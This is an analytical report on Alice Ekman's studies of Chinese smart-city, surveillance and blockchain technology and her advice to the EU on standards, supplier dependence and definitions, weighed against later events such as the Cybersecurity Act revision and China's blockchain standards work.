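# Alice Ekman's recommendations for European policy on Chinese technology and standards

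## Who Alice Ekman is and how Ekman reads China's technology policy

Alice Ekman is a French analyst of China at the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's research agency for foreign and security policy. Since 2019 Ekman has published a series of studies on Chinese digital technology, covering smart cities, blockchain and the digital yuan. Several end with advice to the EU. Ekman wants Europe to settle its own definitions of new technologies, play a larger role in the bodies that set technical standards, and offer other countries networks that can compete with China's.

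Ekman holds a master's degree from the London School of Economics and a doctorate from Sciences Po in Paris on how China practises diplomacy. Earlier posts included research officer at the French embassy in China and consultant at a Paris strategy firm, according to the *Alice Ekman* page of Ifri (Institut français des relations internationales), a Paris think tank. Ekman then headed China research at Ifri before moving to the EUISS in September 2019 as Senior Analyst in charge of Asia. It is unclear whether that is still Ekman's exact title. The EUISS's *Alice Ekman* page gives it, but the list of publications there stops in March 2023, and by March 2026 the institute had a Senior Analyst for Global China, Tim Rühlig, who co-wrote *China* (2026) with Garcia-Herrero. Ekman still writes for the institute, whose *Publications* page lists a commentary by Ekman dated 25 November 2026.

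Five texts carry most of the diagnosis and the advice:

- Ekman's *China's Smart Cities* (2019), a study for Ifri, published in December of that year.
- *Towards Urban Decoupling?* (May 2020), an EUISS brief written with Cristina de Esperanza Picardo.
- Ekman's *Les smart cities* (2020), an article in the autumn issue of the French journal *Politique étrangère*.
- Ekman's *China's Blockchain and Cryptocurrency Ambitions* (2021), an EUISS brief from July.
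- Ekman's *China and the Battle of Coalitions* (2022), an EUISS Chaillot Paper from April.

Ekman wrote two books in French about the wider political setting. *Dernier vol pour Pékin* (2022) is about China's closing to the West, and *Chine-Russie* (2023) is a short essay on China's partnership with Russia.

The EUISS is an EU agency, but its publications carry a notice that the views are the author's alone and do not necessarily reflect those of the European Union, so Ekman's recommendations are not EU policy. Ifri produced the 2019 study in partnership with Capgemini, a large consulting and technology services company, and Ekman did the research before leaving Ifri. The study also carries a notice that the opinions are the author's alone. Still, a reader may fairly bear Capgemini's business in mind when the study describes European companies calling for investment in European technology.

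### Standards, de-risking and economic security

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a set level of quality. Examples include the dimensions of a plug and the protocol that connects one company's phone to another company's mast. States, firms and experts agree on these specifications in standards bodies. Governments are the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and national standards institutes are the members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies have a much larger role in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

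A state has several reasons to want its own specification adopted. Its firms can sell at once while competitors redesign their products. If those firms hold patents on a technique that the standard requires, their competitors must pay for licences. And some technical choices are political ones: the design of a digital currency settles, among other things, whether the central bank can see who paid whom. Xi Jinping put the case openly in October 2019. In a speech that Ekman quotes, the Chinese president called for more research on blockchain standards to increase China's "influence and rule-making power in the global arena". (A blockchain is a shared digital ledger, best known as the technology behind bitcoin.)

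In EU policy, de-risking means reducing dangerous dependence on China without ending trade with it. Economic security means protecting an economy against coercion, supply cut-offs, and the leakage or sabotage of its technology. Both became central to the EU's China policy in 2023, after all five main texts had appeared, and Ekman does not seem to have commented on de-risking by name.

### From pilot project to rule-making

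Ekman describes Chinese technology policy as a sequence, most fully in the case of the smart city, a city whose services run on connected sensors and data. The Chinese version is often called a "safe city" because it centres on security and policing.

The sequence begins when Beijing names a priority, as it did for smart cities in 2012. The housing ministry published a list of pilot cities the next year, and local governments had to carry out the plan. Ekman contrasts this with France, where the mayor of a city such as Nice decides whether to have a smart-city strategy. Blockchain followed a similar course in China. The industry ministry issued its first white paper on the technology in 2016, the year its place in national planning became clear.

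China then tests its technology at home, on a scale that no other country matches. According to official Chinese reports, the country had more than 500 smart-city pilots ready or under construction in January 2019. The consultancy Deloitte counted 90 in Europe. Ekman warns that the Chinese figures are hard to verify, and cites other data suggesting that closer to 400 cities were actually under development in 2018. Blockchain trials ranged from a trade-finance platform with 38 participating banks to the storage of police evidence and the management of army personnel data.

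Ekman argues that China's extensive experimentation matters even though much of it fails, because officials and firms learn by running a system and can then adjust it quickly, while countries that only anticipate possible uses learn much less. The pandemic sped up this experimentation. Chinese developers launched more than 20 blockchain applications in two weeks, and in March 2020 the government announced a recovery plan devoted to "new infrastructure" such as 5G, data centres and artificial intelligence.

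Ekman treats the results with caution. In 2019, surveillance coverage was uneven, bureaucratic obstacles hindered a uniform national network, and some of the tools proved less advanced than outsiders had assumed. The government also sometimes overstated what it had. Acknowledging these limits makes the diagnosis more credible, since the claimed advantage lies in practice and coordination and does not require every Chinese system to be excellent.

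Export is the third stage. Its main diplomatic framework is the Belt and Road, the infrastructure programme Xi launched in 2013 and the government expanded with a "digital silk road" in 2017. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had worked with the Nairobi police since 2014 and signed a $1 billion surveillance deal with Uzbekistan in April 2019. By the end of that year, Ekman reports, it had 73 smart-city surveillance agreements in 52 countries. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington counted these from Huawei's own publications, so the figure covers announced agreements and may overstate what the company built. Huawei also met refusals, as when Kyrgyzstan turned down its $60 million project in 2018 and chose a Russian supplier.

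Chinese companies also donated technology abroad during the pandemic. Huawei gave videoconferencing equipment to the Kenyan government and to Pakistan's health ministry. Dahua, a surveillance camera maker, gave temperature-reading cameras to Lebanon's health ministry and to public institutions in Thailand. Ekman notes in the article that some of the medical robots and cloud services sent abroad at that time could find wider uses afterwards, but she does not trace any donation to a later contract.

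The training courses are Ekman's most distinctive evidence because they come from the Chinese government's own catalogue. Three of the courses offered to foreign officials and engineers in October 2019 dealt with smart cities. One, "Building Smart Cities under the Belt and Road Initiative", was for officials from countries that had signed a Belt and Road agreement, and included visits to Chinese cities. Another, supported by the commerce ministry, covered telecommunications and equipment maintenance, including 4G and 5G, cloud computing and new fibre-optic standards. Its participants also toured the headquarters of leading Chinese companies. The third was on urban planning, with classes on the smart city and the "smart society" in China.

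Such courses help to sell equipment, and Ekman argues that they also teach governments what to do with it. Officials from 36 countries had received training in what the catalogue called a "positive energy public-opinion guidance system", which Ekman calls a euphemism for censorship and propaganda. Another course dealt with "ethnic policies and practices", and China was also presenting its surveillance of cities in Xinjiang, the region where it has detained large numbers of Uyghur Muslims, as a model for fighting terrorism. The catalogue shows only what Beijing wanted to teach, and Ekman offers little evidence of what the officials did when they got home.

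The last stage is rule-making. Chinese technology already in use abroad gives Chinese specifications an advantage, because a city that has bought one system will usually want the next to work with it. Ekman also sees a direct Chinese effort in the standards bodies. For blockchain, this included leading an international research group on standardisation from 2018. In the 2022 paper, the ambition extends well beyond technology. Ekman writes that China's leaders think their country should be the leading norm-setter in global governance, and describes their attempts at the United Nations to redefine terms such as "human rights" and "democracy". More recently, Ekman told the French magazine *Challenges*, in a remark the EUISS reproduces, that Beijing was seeking to build a technological hub "that becomes a reference for the entire world".

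Ekman's evidence is weakest for this last link. She documents the intention thoroughly, often in Xi's own words, and the exports reasonably well. She gives far less evidence that foreign governments adopted Chinese standards because they had first bought Chinese equipment or sent their engineers on a course.

Throughout, Ekman treats the smart city as a field of competition between companies and also between "political and social systems". She bases this on how the technology works in China. Police there combine camera data with names and identity numbers, whereas French law at the time of the 2019 study limited smart-city operators to anonymised data. A government that buys the Chinese version acquires capabilities that suit a one-party state, and some governments want it for that reason. Ekman adds that a technology partner of China can become a security partner by moving on to dual-use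 or military equipment.

The list of customers fits this reading only in part. Ekman says that Chinese companies sell to every kind of political system, and mentions that Chinese drones were used in Spanish and Italian cities during the pandemic. Valletta and Duisburg, both in the EU, had smart-city projects with Huawei. A German town hall that wants cheaper online services is not taking sides between political systems. Ekman's view explains what Beijing promotes, and why interior ministries buy so often, more persuasively than it explains why cities in general choose Chinese suppliers.

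### The forecast of two systems

Ekman forecast from this diagnosis in 2019 that two types of smart city would probably emerge, one built on American and allied technology and the other on Chinese technology, each with its own infrastructure, networks and standards. The two would work together poorly, and cities would find it hard to combine parts from both. Technological decoupling is the usual name for this splitting of Chinese and Western technology into separate systems that no longer rely on each other.

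American pressure was pushing Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own. By the end of October 2019, the US Commerce Department had more than 200 Chinese companies and organisations on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. Huawei, facing the loss of Google's services, was developing its own operating system, Harmony. Ekman thought makers of cameras, facial recognition and microchips might also develop replacements, with state funding. If they succeeded, China would have a complete smart-city package without foreign parts and little reason to keep it compatible with other systems.

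Ekman has since softened the forecast in some ways and strengthened it in others. In the 2020 article, Ekman described "varied" models with increasingly incompatible products and norms, which allows for more than two, and acknowledged that China still depended heavily on foreign semiconductors. In the 2022 paper, written just after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Ekman described a wider split and thought that countries under Western sanctions might jointly promote alternative standards in finance, logistics, and military and space technology. By the end of that year, in *Dernier vol pour Pékin*, Ekman was calling the result "bimondialisation", a globalisation divided between hostile groups of countries.

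Some later events fit this reading. In June 2025 a Chinese state-owned utility invited bids to replace the control systems of 67 wind turbines at the Kangbao wind farm in Hebei province. The controllers were to be replaced because they came from Europe, and the turbines were neither broken nor outdated, according to *Secure and controllable*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. One tender is a small sample, but a plan to remove equipment from working turbines is stronger evidence of separation than speeches about self-reliance. China's partnership with Russia also fits. An unsigned EUISS commentary on the G7 summit of June 2026 notes that the latest joint declaration by Beijing and Moscow covered AI governance and technological standards, and that China was using Huawei's 5G networks and Chinese AI platforms to spread alternative norms in the "Global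 South". Around the same time, Ekman told the news agency AFP, in comments relayed by the EUISS, that the summit's success would depend on whether members could cooperate again on issues including critical minerals and digital matters.

Other evidence weighs against a clean break. The EUISS reports that, after Donald Trump and Xi met in October 2025, Ekman told Radio France that "strong interdependencies still exist" and that Washington and Beijing could both still use them as leverage. Ekman called the moment "a period of transition", which is consistent with the forecast but gives no date for it. Europe also remains tied to China. In *EU*, a chapter of a report by a network of European think tanks, Arcesati (2026) describes the exclusion of Chinese entities from large parts of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, but finds that policy cannot quickly undo deep ties in science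 and business. In its report on Czechia, the Prague-based Institute of International Relations (IIR, 2026) found that industry relies heavily on Chinese components and that Chinese solar equipment is widely used, although the political debate there treats Chinese technology largely as a security matter.

Ekman predicted poor interoperability between city systems, and neither set of facts quite tests that. A Chinese turbine controller may follow the same international standards as the European one it replaces, and a Czech carmaker can fit Chinese parts without adopting a Chinese standard. The better test would be whether cities that bought from Huawei can still add Western equipment at a reasonable cost. The Kangbao tender and the Czech case do suggest that separation can be uneven, with Chinese buyers removing European technology while European buyers keep using China's. That would be worse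 for Europe than the symmetrical split forecast in 2019, because Europe would lose influence over Chinese systems while still depending on Chinese technology.

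## How dependence on Chinese digital infrastructure arises and how Europe could limit it

Ekman's 2019 smart-city study offers a practical explanation for why European buyers keep using Chinese technology. The parts of a smart city have to exchange data, such as cameras with traffic lights and traffic lights with the ambulance service. Ekman argues that this need for interoperability, the ability of systems from different suppliers to work together, favours the first supplier. A city that has bought one service will most likely buy the next from the same company, or from a fully compatible company from the same country. A city can therefore change supplier and still depend on China, because the easiest replacement for one Chinese company may be another.

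Ekman considers security sensors, such as cameras, the core of the smart city because their data can also serve parking, street lighting, waste collection and the water and energy networks. According to 2018 figures, three Chinese companies (Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview) took almost 30% of the world's video-surveillance revenue.

The Chinese state adds to the advantage because it can coordinate private and state-owned companies so that a foreign city receives a single offer for a complete system. Ekman writes that city governments often have little capacity to judge the security and geopolitical implications of such an offer. Chinese authorities also have ties with many local governments in Europe. MERICS (2021), a Berlin institute that studies China, found that seven of Austria's nine regions had a partnership with a Chinese province and that twelve of France's 18 regions kept offices in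 China. European companies lack equivalent access to Chinese cities because Beijing supervises city governments closely and the Chinese market still disfavours foreign companies.

The final cause of dependence is the cost of replacing Chinese equipment. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the source of the count of Huawei agreements that Ekman cites, makes this point most clearly. It warns that high replacement costs may leave countries "locked-in" once they have adopted the company's equipment. Ekman's study comes close to the same point when it describes US federal agencies removing Chinese-made cameras in 2019 to comply with a ban by Congress. For this it cites a Bloomberg article whose headline calls the cameras "almost impossible to remove".

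### An illustration: a city that starts with cameras

In an invented example, a city of 200,000 inhabitants wants 300 cameras for its centre. A Chinese supplier offers the cameras and video management software for €2 million, and a European competitor offers them for €2.6 million. The procurement office compares price and picture quality and chooses the cheaper offer. Nobody asks who will be able to log in for remote maintenance, because no one is responsible for checking.

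Three years later the city wants traffic lights that respond to congestion. The first supplier can run them from the cameras already on the poles, and charges €1 million. A competitor with an equally good product charges €1.4 million, because it must first build a connection to the first supplier's video software. The city stays with the first supplier to save €400,000, then makes the same choice for parking and for the control room where the police and fire service watch the video.

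After ten years the city has four services on one platform. To replace the cameras, it must also replace or reconnect the other three services, retrain staff and convert the video archive, at a cost of perhaps €6 million. Each purchase made financial sense on its own, but no tender included the cost of switching to another platform.

The city remains dependent on its supplier mainly because the competitor would charge €400,000 more. That gap would have been much smaller if the first contract had obliged the supplier to publish how its software exchanges data. A German or American supplier with closed software could trap the city in the same way, but dependence on a Chinese supplier exposes it to a different risk. Ekman notes that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to work with the country's intelligence services on request.

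### Huawei's agreements and the European cases

In a footnote, Ekman attributes the count of 73 agreements to information published by Huawei, but the CSIS researchers also used data from two research institutes, government websites and news reports. The count is still imprecise, because memoranda of understanding and signed contracts count equally, and a single agreement may cover a whole country or one private commercial development. It excludes projects with no security element, such as online public services.

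CSIS found that 71% of the agreements were in countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, considered partly free or not free. The same share were in middle-income countries, and CSIS concluded that income seemed to predict a purchase as well as political freedom did. This is another reason to doubt that buyers are choosing between political systems, since many of these governments may simply have wanted something affordable.

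CSIS also found evidence for Ekman's concern that buyers cannot judge what they are offered. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the Kenyan regions its systems covered, but Kenya's police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment.

Other totals are larger and vaguer. Ekman reports that the number of countries using Huawei's smart-city technology rose from 20 to 40 between 2014 and 2017, an estimate based on the company's own figures. Huawei has since claimed more than 160 smart cities in over 100 countries and regions, according to Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei's Smart Cities creep*. The campaign group adds that the products range from fibre-optic cable to camera networks, depending on the city. None of these totals measures dependence, which would require knowing what each city bought next, from whom, and what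 the other bidders would have charged.

Ekman cautions in the study's conclusion that most smart cities were still pilots or experiments and that announcements far outnumbered finished projects. This caution applies to the European examples too. Ekman names Valletta, Monaco and Duisburg as places that had "begun the construction" of smart cities with Huawei, but gives no detail about the first two. The examples show little more than that Huawei had a presence in Europe.

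Duisburg, an industrial city in western Germany, is better documented, and it turned out differently from what the study implied. The city signed a memorandum with Huawei, mainly about online administration, and later let it lapse. The city's China representative told AFP, in a 2023 report carried by The Local, that nothing concrete had come of it. The representative called the reasons for the lapse "technical", but city officials had told the South China Morning Post in November 2022 that they would not renew the agreement for the time being because of relations between Russia and China. Duisburg left easily, but it had nothing installed to remove, so its exit doesn't show whether a city with a working system could do the same.

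Belgrade, which is outside the EU, is the strongest case for Ekman's mechanism, in which a first purchase leads to more from the same supplier. The first purchase there was in 2017, and in 2019 Ekman described the city's camera network as small and incomplete. Belgrade now has thousands of cameras, according to the European Values Center's *China's Digital Footprint Expands Through Serbia*, and leaked documents show the authorities adding new Huawei software and services, often at steep discounts. But the discounts suggest that Huawei still had to compete on price, or at least thought it worth paying to keep the customer.

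Public resistance has slowed one part of the Belgrade project. Serbian law provides no basis for facial recognition, the interior ministry in 2021 withdrew a draft law that would have provided one, and the authorities say they have not switched on the software. The wider network has kept growing. Privacy International's *Serbia's Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns* summarises a March 2026 investigation in which the Balkan news organisation BIRN found surveillance technology in schools, hospitals and public transport and warned that biometric systems were spreading faster than legal safeguards.

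### Ekman's advice and Ekman's observations

Ekman and Cristina de Esperanza Picardo published the brief *Towards Urban Decoupling?* on 14 May 2020, between the two longer smart-city texts. Its summary on EUISS's *Cristina de Esperanza Picardo* page gives the same diagnosis as those texts, that the pandemic had sped up both China's smart-city programme and its promotion abroad. Ekman describes the autumn article as a continuation of earlier work, including the brief. Neither that article nor the 2019 study makes recommendations to the EU, so they don't show what advice, if any, the brief gives.

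In some passages of the 2019 study that could pass for advice, Ekman is reporting others' views or making forecasts. She reports that EU institutions and several member states wanted "strategic autonomy" in key technologies, and that large European companies thought Europe should invest in its own systems to avoid depending too much on either China or the United States. She expected Europe to take this approach in smart cities, and expected its data-protection law to make foreign suppliers adapt their products.

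The study describes what a European alternative might look like. In Nice, the French defence and electronics company Thales was leading a group of 15 companies, each with its own speciality, such as biometrics or crowd management, to develop "safe city" systems. Thales, Bouygues and other French companies were also considering how to make their products work together so that they could offer cities a fuller package. That would compete directly with the Chinese offer, since a mayor who wants a single working system has little use for separate products.

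Ekman also discussed the subject in August 2020 on a CSIS podcast, *What's Driving China's Smart City Development?* Its description mentions the risks for other countries and how the United States should respond, but not a European response.

Elsewhere, Ekman advises the EU to offer other countries networks that can compete with China's. Of Ekman's explicit recommendations, this one addresses dependence most directly, and the offer would have to extend to places like Belgrade.

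### The EU's rules on high-risk suppliers

EU policy has so far concentrated on keeping certain suppliers out, starting with mobile networks. In 2020 member states agreed on the 5G toolbox, a set of security measures that included restrictions on high-risk suppliers but let each government decide how far to apply them. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) describes the European Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act as the natural next step.

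The proposal went much further than the toolbox. According to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026), it would have let the EU identify high-risk suppliers and "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" and exclude them from relevant supply chains in 18 sectors, including energy, transport and communications. Mobile operators would have had 36 months to remove those suppliers' equipment.

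Governments and companies then pushed back. In June the Dutch justice minister told parliament that the power to designate whole countries could have far-reaching economic, legal and geopolitical consequences, and that the criteria were not clear enough. EU governments also proposed a more flexible deadline for operators that would depend on the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to a Reuters report summarised in Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

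By the end of November, member states had reportedly dropped the power to designate countries. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, notes that the rule could have applied to any non-EU country, although most people understood it to be about China. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

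Parts of this fit Ekman's diagnosis, though nothing suggests that Ekman's work caused them. They fit mainly because the EU would judge a supplier once, so a town hall would no longer have to work out alone whether a camera company answers to a foreign intelligence service. The retreat on countries weakens that fit. Ekman's mechanism allows for a city to move from one Chinese supplier to another compatible one, and a list of named companies will cover the new supplier only if someone keeps the list up to date.

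The proposed law has two other gaps. It covers 18 critical infrastructure sectors, and whether these include a town's cameras or parking system depends on how the final text defines them. The law could remove Huawei from a network, but it cannot supply the competitive alternatives that Ekman advises Europe to offer, either in the EU or in Belgrade.

### Whether buyers are really trapped

Many buyers choose Chinese technology knowing its risks, which challenges Ekman's account. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, found that countries of strategic importance to Beijing were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance technology, but so were countries with high crime rates. Domestic conditions can make the technology attractive despite known concerns about security and privacy. Serbian officials, for example, became interested after Chinese police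 used facial recognition to find a suspect within three days of receiving his photographs from the Serbian police.

If that is right, better information for town halls would change fewer decisions than Ekman's account suggests. A mayor may understand the risk and still accept it, because the savings go to the city budget while much of the risk falls on the country as a whole. European mobile operators employ network engineers and security staff, so ignorance hardly explains why they bought Chinese equipment on a large scale. This strengthens the case for making the decision above the level of the buyer, but for a different reason from Ekman's.

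The best available evidence, from the debate over the Cybersecurity Act, mostly supports Ekman against a second challenge, that buyers can replace the equipment if they have to. Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) reports that the heads of 17 European telecoms operators warned that compulsory removal could use up the money needed for 5G and 6G networks and disrupt services. A study by SEO Amsterdam Economics, reported by Xinhua, estimated that Dutch businesses would lose between €290 million and €2.2 billion in the first year.

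Everyone in this chain has an interest in a high figure. The operators would pay for the removal, a Dutch–Chinese business council commissioned the study, and both news outlets belong to the Chinese state. The cost is also very uncertain, since the top of the Dutch range is more than seven times the bottom. But the objection only makes sense if removal is expensive, so opponents of the rules are in effect arguing that the lock-in is real. They treat the high cost as a reason to keep the equipment, whereas for Ekman it would be a reason not to have bought it.

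Both views can be right, depending on whether a city already has the equipment. For a city that does, replacing it at the end of its normal life costs far less than removing it early, which supports a flexible deadline. A city that has yet to buy can avoid the problem for the price of a better first contract. Ekman found that most smart-city projects were still pilots in 2019, so a rule on new purchases would have been cheap then. Each year of delay has left more cities with equipment that is expensive to replace.

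Experts also disagree about how far such measures can go. A *Digital Power China* report published by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that de-risking is necessary but calls it virtually impossible to cut dependence enough to give Europe the security it wants. It argues that the cost would be enormous and that nobody is realistically willing to pay it. MERICS, in an audit of Europe's resilience towards China, is less resigned and criticises member states for doing too little. It says that defence spending, the push for deregulation and the attention Washington demands compete for money and political effort. The two views are compatible, since Europe could do a good deal more than it does now and still remain dependent.

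### Leverage over Beijing

If Europe cannot remove its dependence, it can try to make sure that China also depends on Europe. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig take this approach in their March 2026 paper for the EUISS on how Europe can use its economic leverage over Beijing. Garcia-Herrero is an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, and Rühlig is Ekman's colleague. They start from China's economic vulnerability and the structural slowdown behind it, whereas Ekman's smart-city texts start from China's growing strength. This is partly because Ekman was writing when Huawei was still signing up new cities quickly.

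Technology that China cannot yet make for itself is a source of leverage. MERICS notes that European companies control chokepoints in some critical supply chains, including advanced semiconductor fabrication, but that Europe is falling behind in developing new technologies and setting standards for them.

The 2019 study notes that China's national camera network, Skynet, still used American and European components, and that the Netherlands had stopped licensing the export of one of them. Ekman expected such restrictions to delay the network at first, but also to hasten the switch to Chinese parts. Restricting exports therefore reduces the supplier's leverage over time. That leverage can also shrink without restrictions, as it did when the Chinese utility set out to replace European controllers in working wind turbines.

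The main objection to the strategy concerns raw materials. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and wind turbines, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. Cutting off these metals would also do damage sooner than cutting off European chipmaking machines. A motor factory stops when it runs out of magnets, while a chip plant that cannot buy new machines can keep using the ones it has, at least for a while. China would therefore probably be in the stronger position in a confrontation lasting months. Europe's position would improve if the confrontation lasted years, provided that it used the time to find other sources of minerals and China had not learned to build the machines by then.

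Beijing can also retaliate against producers who have no part in technology policy. MERICS's audit lists duties on European cognac and pork and an anti-subsidy investigation into dairy products. Any government that threatens to withhold chip machinery has to be ready for opposition from its own farmers, and a coalition of 27 governments will find that harder to handle than Beijing does.

Leverage also does little to help the city with the cameras switch suppliers. It might deter Beijing from exploiting a dependence, for example by cutting off software updates during a dispute, but it would not make it cheaper to buy the next set of traffic lights from another company.

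## Defining technologies and coordinating Europe's voice in standards bodies

Switching suppliers costs less when competing products follow the same published specification, so a city that wants to avoid lock-in has an interest in who writes it. Ekman's fullest advice on definitions and standards bodies is in the July 2021 brief on blockchain.

### How a blockchain works and what China changed

A blockchain is a list of records that many computers hold in identical copies. The computers add new records in batches called blocks. Each block includes a checksum, a short code calculated from the previous block's contents. If someone alters an old record, the checksum for its block changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block. A forger would have to recalculate every later block and get most of the other computers to accept the result. People who do not trust one another can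 therefore share a record without a central authority to keep it.

The protection depends on who runs the computers. In an open, or permissionless, blockchain such as bitcoin's, anyone may join and write to the ledger without giving a name. In a permissioned blockchain, the owner decides who may take part. If five of a permissioned ledger's seven operators answer to the same ministry, the ministry can order them to rewrite last week's entries, and all the checksums will match afterwards.

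Chinese officials had a reason to want control over blockchains. In 2018 a student at Peking University used Ethereum, an open blockchain, to get criticism of a sexual harassment case past the censors. Months later, Ekman notes, the internet regulator issued rules requiring blockchain platforms to collect users' data and give the authorities access to it. In the type of blockchain that Beijing now promotes, officials can intervene in an emergency, roll back data, reverse transactions and, in extreme situations, shut the system down. Ekman remarks that some may wonder whether this is still a blockchain.

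The main example is the Blockchain-based Service Network (BSN), a platform that lets companies build blockchain applications without setting up their own servers. It opened for commercial use in April 2020. According to DigiChina (2021), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, the State Information Center, a government think tank, leads the association that governs the network. Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong start-up, designed the network and can censor or delete whole chains that break the rules. Users have to prove their identity to the operator.

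The BSN is less uniform than this suggests. It connected from the start to several open blockchains, including Ethereum, and its operators keep the platform for foreign users physically separate from the domestic one. The foreign platform ran partly in Amazon's data centres in Paris and California, even though the network was supposed to free China from American technology.

### From a lead in deployment to a lead in rules

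Several blockchain protocols were competing internationally in 2021, and none was dominant. Ekman argues that in such a market the country that offers others working infrastructure gains a first-mover advantage, because later entrants have to make their systems compatible with it. The BSN was also cheap. Red Date's chief executive said that running a node, a computer that takes part in the network, would cost hundreds of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of thousands for a company that built its own with a cloud provider. A port authority that accepted such an offer would write its customs software to the BSN's specifications, and shipping companies that wanted to exchange data with the port would have to do the same. By the time a standards body considered blockchain protocols, the Chinese delegates would already have a working system with users.

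The planned universal digital payment network was meant to give the digital currencies of different central banks a single method of transfer. The BSN's developers expected a test version in late 2021 and the full network within five years. Every central bank that joined would have accepted a transfer procedure designed in China.

China was working on the formal rules at the same time. It led the international research group on standardisation and, in 2020, set up a national blockchain standards committee of more than 70 researchers and experts. Ekman also cites the 3,547 blockchain patents China announced in the first half of 2019, more than in all of 2018 and over half of the world's total.

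The patent count is the weakest part of this case. It comes from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and a patent gives its owner influence over a standard only if the standard requires the patented technique. Cyrille Artho, a software engineer, and Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese politics, cite a later figure in their chapter of *Europe's Strategic Technology Autonomy from China* (2023), edited by Rühlig. China's industry ministry claimed that the country accounted for 84% of the world's blockchain patent applications, but according to the headline of the article they cite, only a fifth are approved.

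Ekman did not expect the BSN to succeed everywhere. The United States had banned China Mobile, one of the companies behind it, and she thought this and other tensions with Washington would put off some customers. She expected the EU's neighbourhood and parts of South-East Asia, Africa and Latin America to be more open to it. Beijing had also sought partners inside the EU, where Slovakia hosted the first blockchain summit between China and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe in December 2019.

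### What became of the network

The BSN grew slowly abroad at first. It launched with 128 nodes, eight of them overseas, according to China Daily's *Commercial use of China's blockchain-based service network kicks off*. Its developers planned to have about 50 overseas in 2021. At the end of 2022, Artho and Creemers could list only seven foreign locations, and they found little evidence of international cooperation beyond a portal in Singapore and another planned in South Korea. They considered many of the applications vanity projects, such as digital gift certificates and customer loyalty cards.

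Anoosh Kumar writes in CSIS's *China's Blockchain Playbook* that the BSN had nodes in more than 20 countries by early 2025. But a node is only a point of access, and the count does not show how many people use the network or for what. Kumar also puts the number of nodes inside China at "over 120", almost the same as at the launch five years earlier.

Beijing may since have shifted its attention elsewhere. In October 2026 the Communist Party's cyberspace commission published a plan to largely complete a "national blockchain network" by 2030. Xinhua's *China proposes basic establishment of national blockchain network by 2030* (2026) mentions neither the BSN nor the universal payment network, and it is unclear how the national network relates to either. ChinaTechNews' *China sets 2030 target for national blockchain network* (2026) reports that the network will have a central backbone and regional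 hubs, and that the plan does not describe it as operational.

Parts of the network are already in commercial use, however. By the end of May 2026, one Chinese insurer had issued more than 100,000 cargo policies on its shipping and trade chain, with total cover of over 17 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Securities News' *国家区块链网络提速“一单制”保险业务规模化部署* (2026).

China has meanwhile gained ground in the standards bodies. Kumar reports that a proposal led by the technology company Tencent became the first blockchain standard adopted by a UN body. In *我国牵头的区块链国际标准在国际标准化组织（ISO）立项*, Li (2026) reported for the state broadcaster CCTV that ISO had approved a Chinese-led project on "blockchain as a service" in the summer of 2026. The BSN sells this kind of product. The standard will cover how operators build and run such platforms, how they manage the programs on them, and who can access the data.

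China did turn a lead in blockchain into some influence over the rules, but apparently by a more direct route than the one Ekman feared. There is little sign that foreign customers adopted the BSN and, with it, its specifications. Experience at home and people to write proposals seem to have been enough. The Shanghai Municipal Government now links domestic use directly to standards-writing. Under its list of demonstration projects, *2026年重大示范应用工程“揭榜挂帅”项目榜单*, companies that use the national network's Shanghai hub in their supply chains must also produce a set of standards documents. For Europe, this makes work in the standards committees more urgent than competing for customers abroad, at least in blockchain.

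### Should the EU refuse the word?

Ekman first recommends that the EU "fine-tune its own conception of blockchain" and potentially refuse to apply the word to "non-transparent and centrally controlled systems". She argues that China's version has lost fundamental elements of the original technology, and that Beijing's insistence on the name is already causing confusion.

Ekman expects a clear definition of blockchain to help member states develop a type at home that fits their interests and values, and recognise networks that might threaten their national sovereignty. It would also help them cooperate with central banks outside Europe, since countries with a similar idea of blockchain could link their digital currencies or develop them together.

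However, engineers commonly call permissioned ledgers blockchains. ISO 22739, ISO's vocabulary for the field, defines a blockchain as confirmed blocks in an append-only chain joined by cryptographic links, and treats permission separately. NIST, the American standards institute, divides blockchain networks into permissionless and permissioned ones. The EU's own public blockchain is permissioned too, because only approved organisations run its nodes, so a rule that reserved the word for open systems would exclude it.

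Ekman's wording mostly avoids this objection because she doesn't mention permission. The EU's nodes are spread across its member states, so no single government can rewrite the ledger. Her wording also covers a problem that the usual distinction misses, which is that very few participants can control a blockchain that is open to everyone. DigiChina lists EOS, a blockchain that Ekman says the Chinese government favours, as open. Yet only 21 main nodes approve all of its transactions, and 12 of those were in China when Ekman wrote.

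But "non-transparent and centrally controlled" also describes systems that nobody in Brussels would worry about. Five European banks might, for ordinary commercial reasons, share a ledger that outsiders cannot read and set up a joint company to run it. The power to reverse transactions is not unique to the BSN either. In 2016 most of Ethereum's users agreed to a new version of the ledger that undid a large theft. Artho and Creemers point out that European data-protection law will require blockchains that can "forget" data, so somebody in a European system must be able to delete it. The BSN differs in who can order a change and in whether a court independent of the government could stop it.

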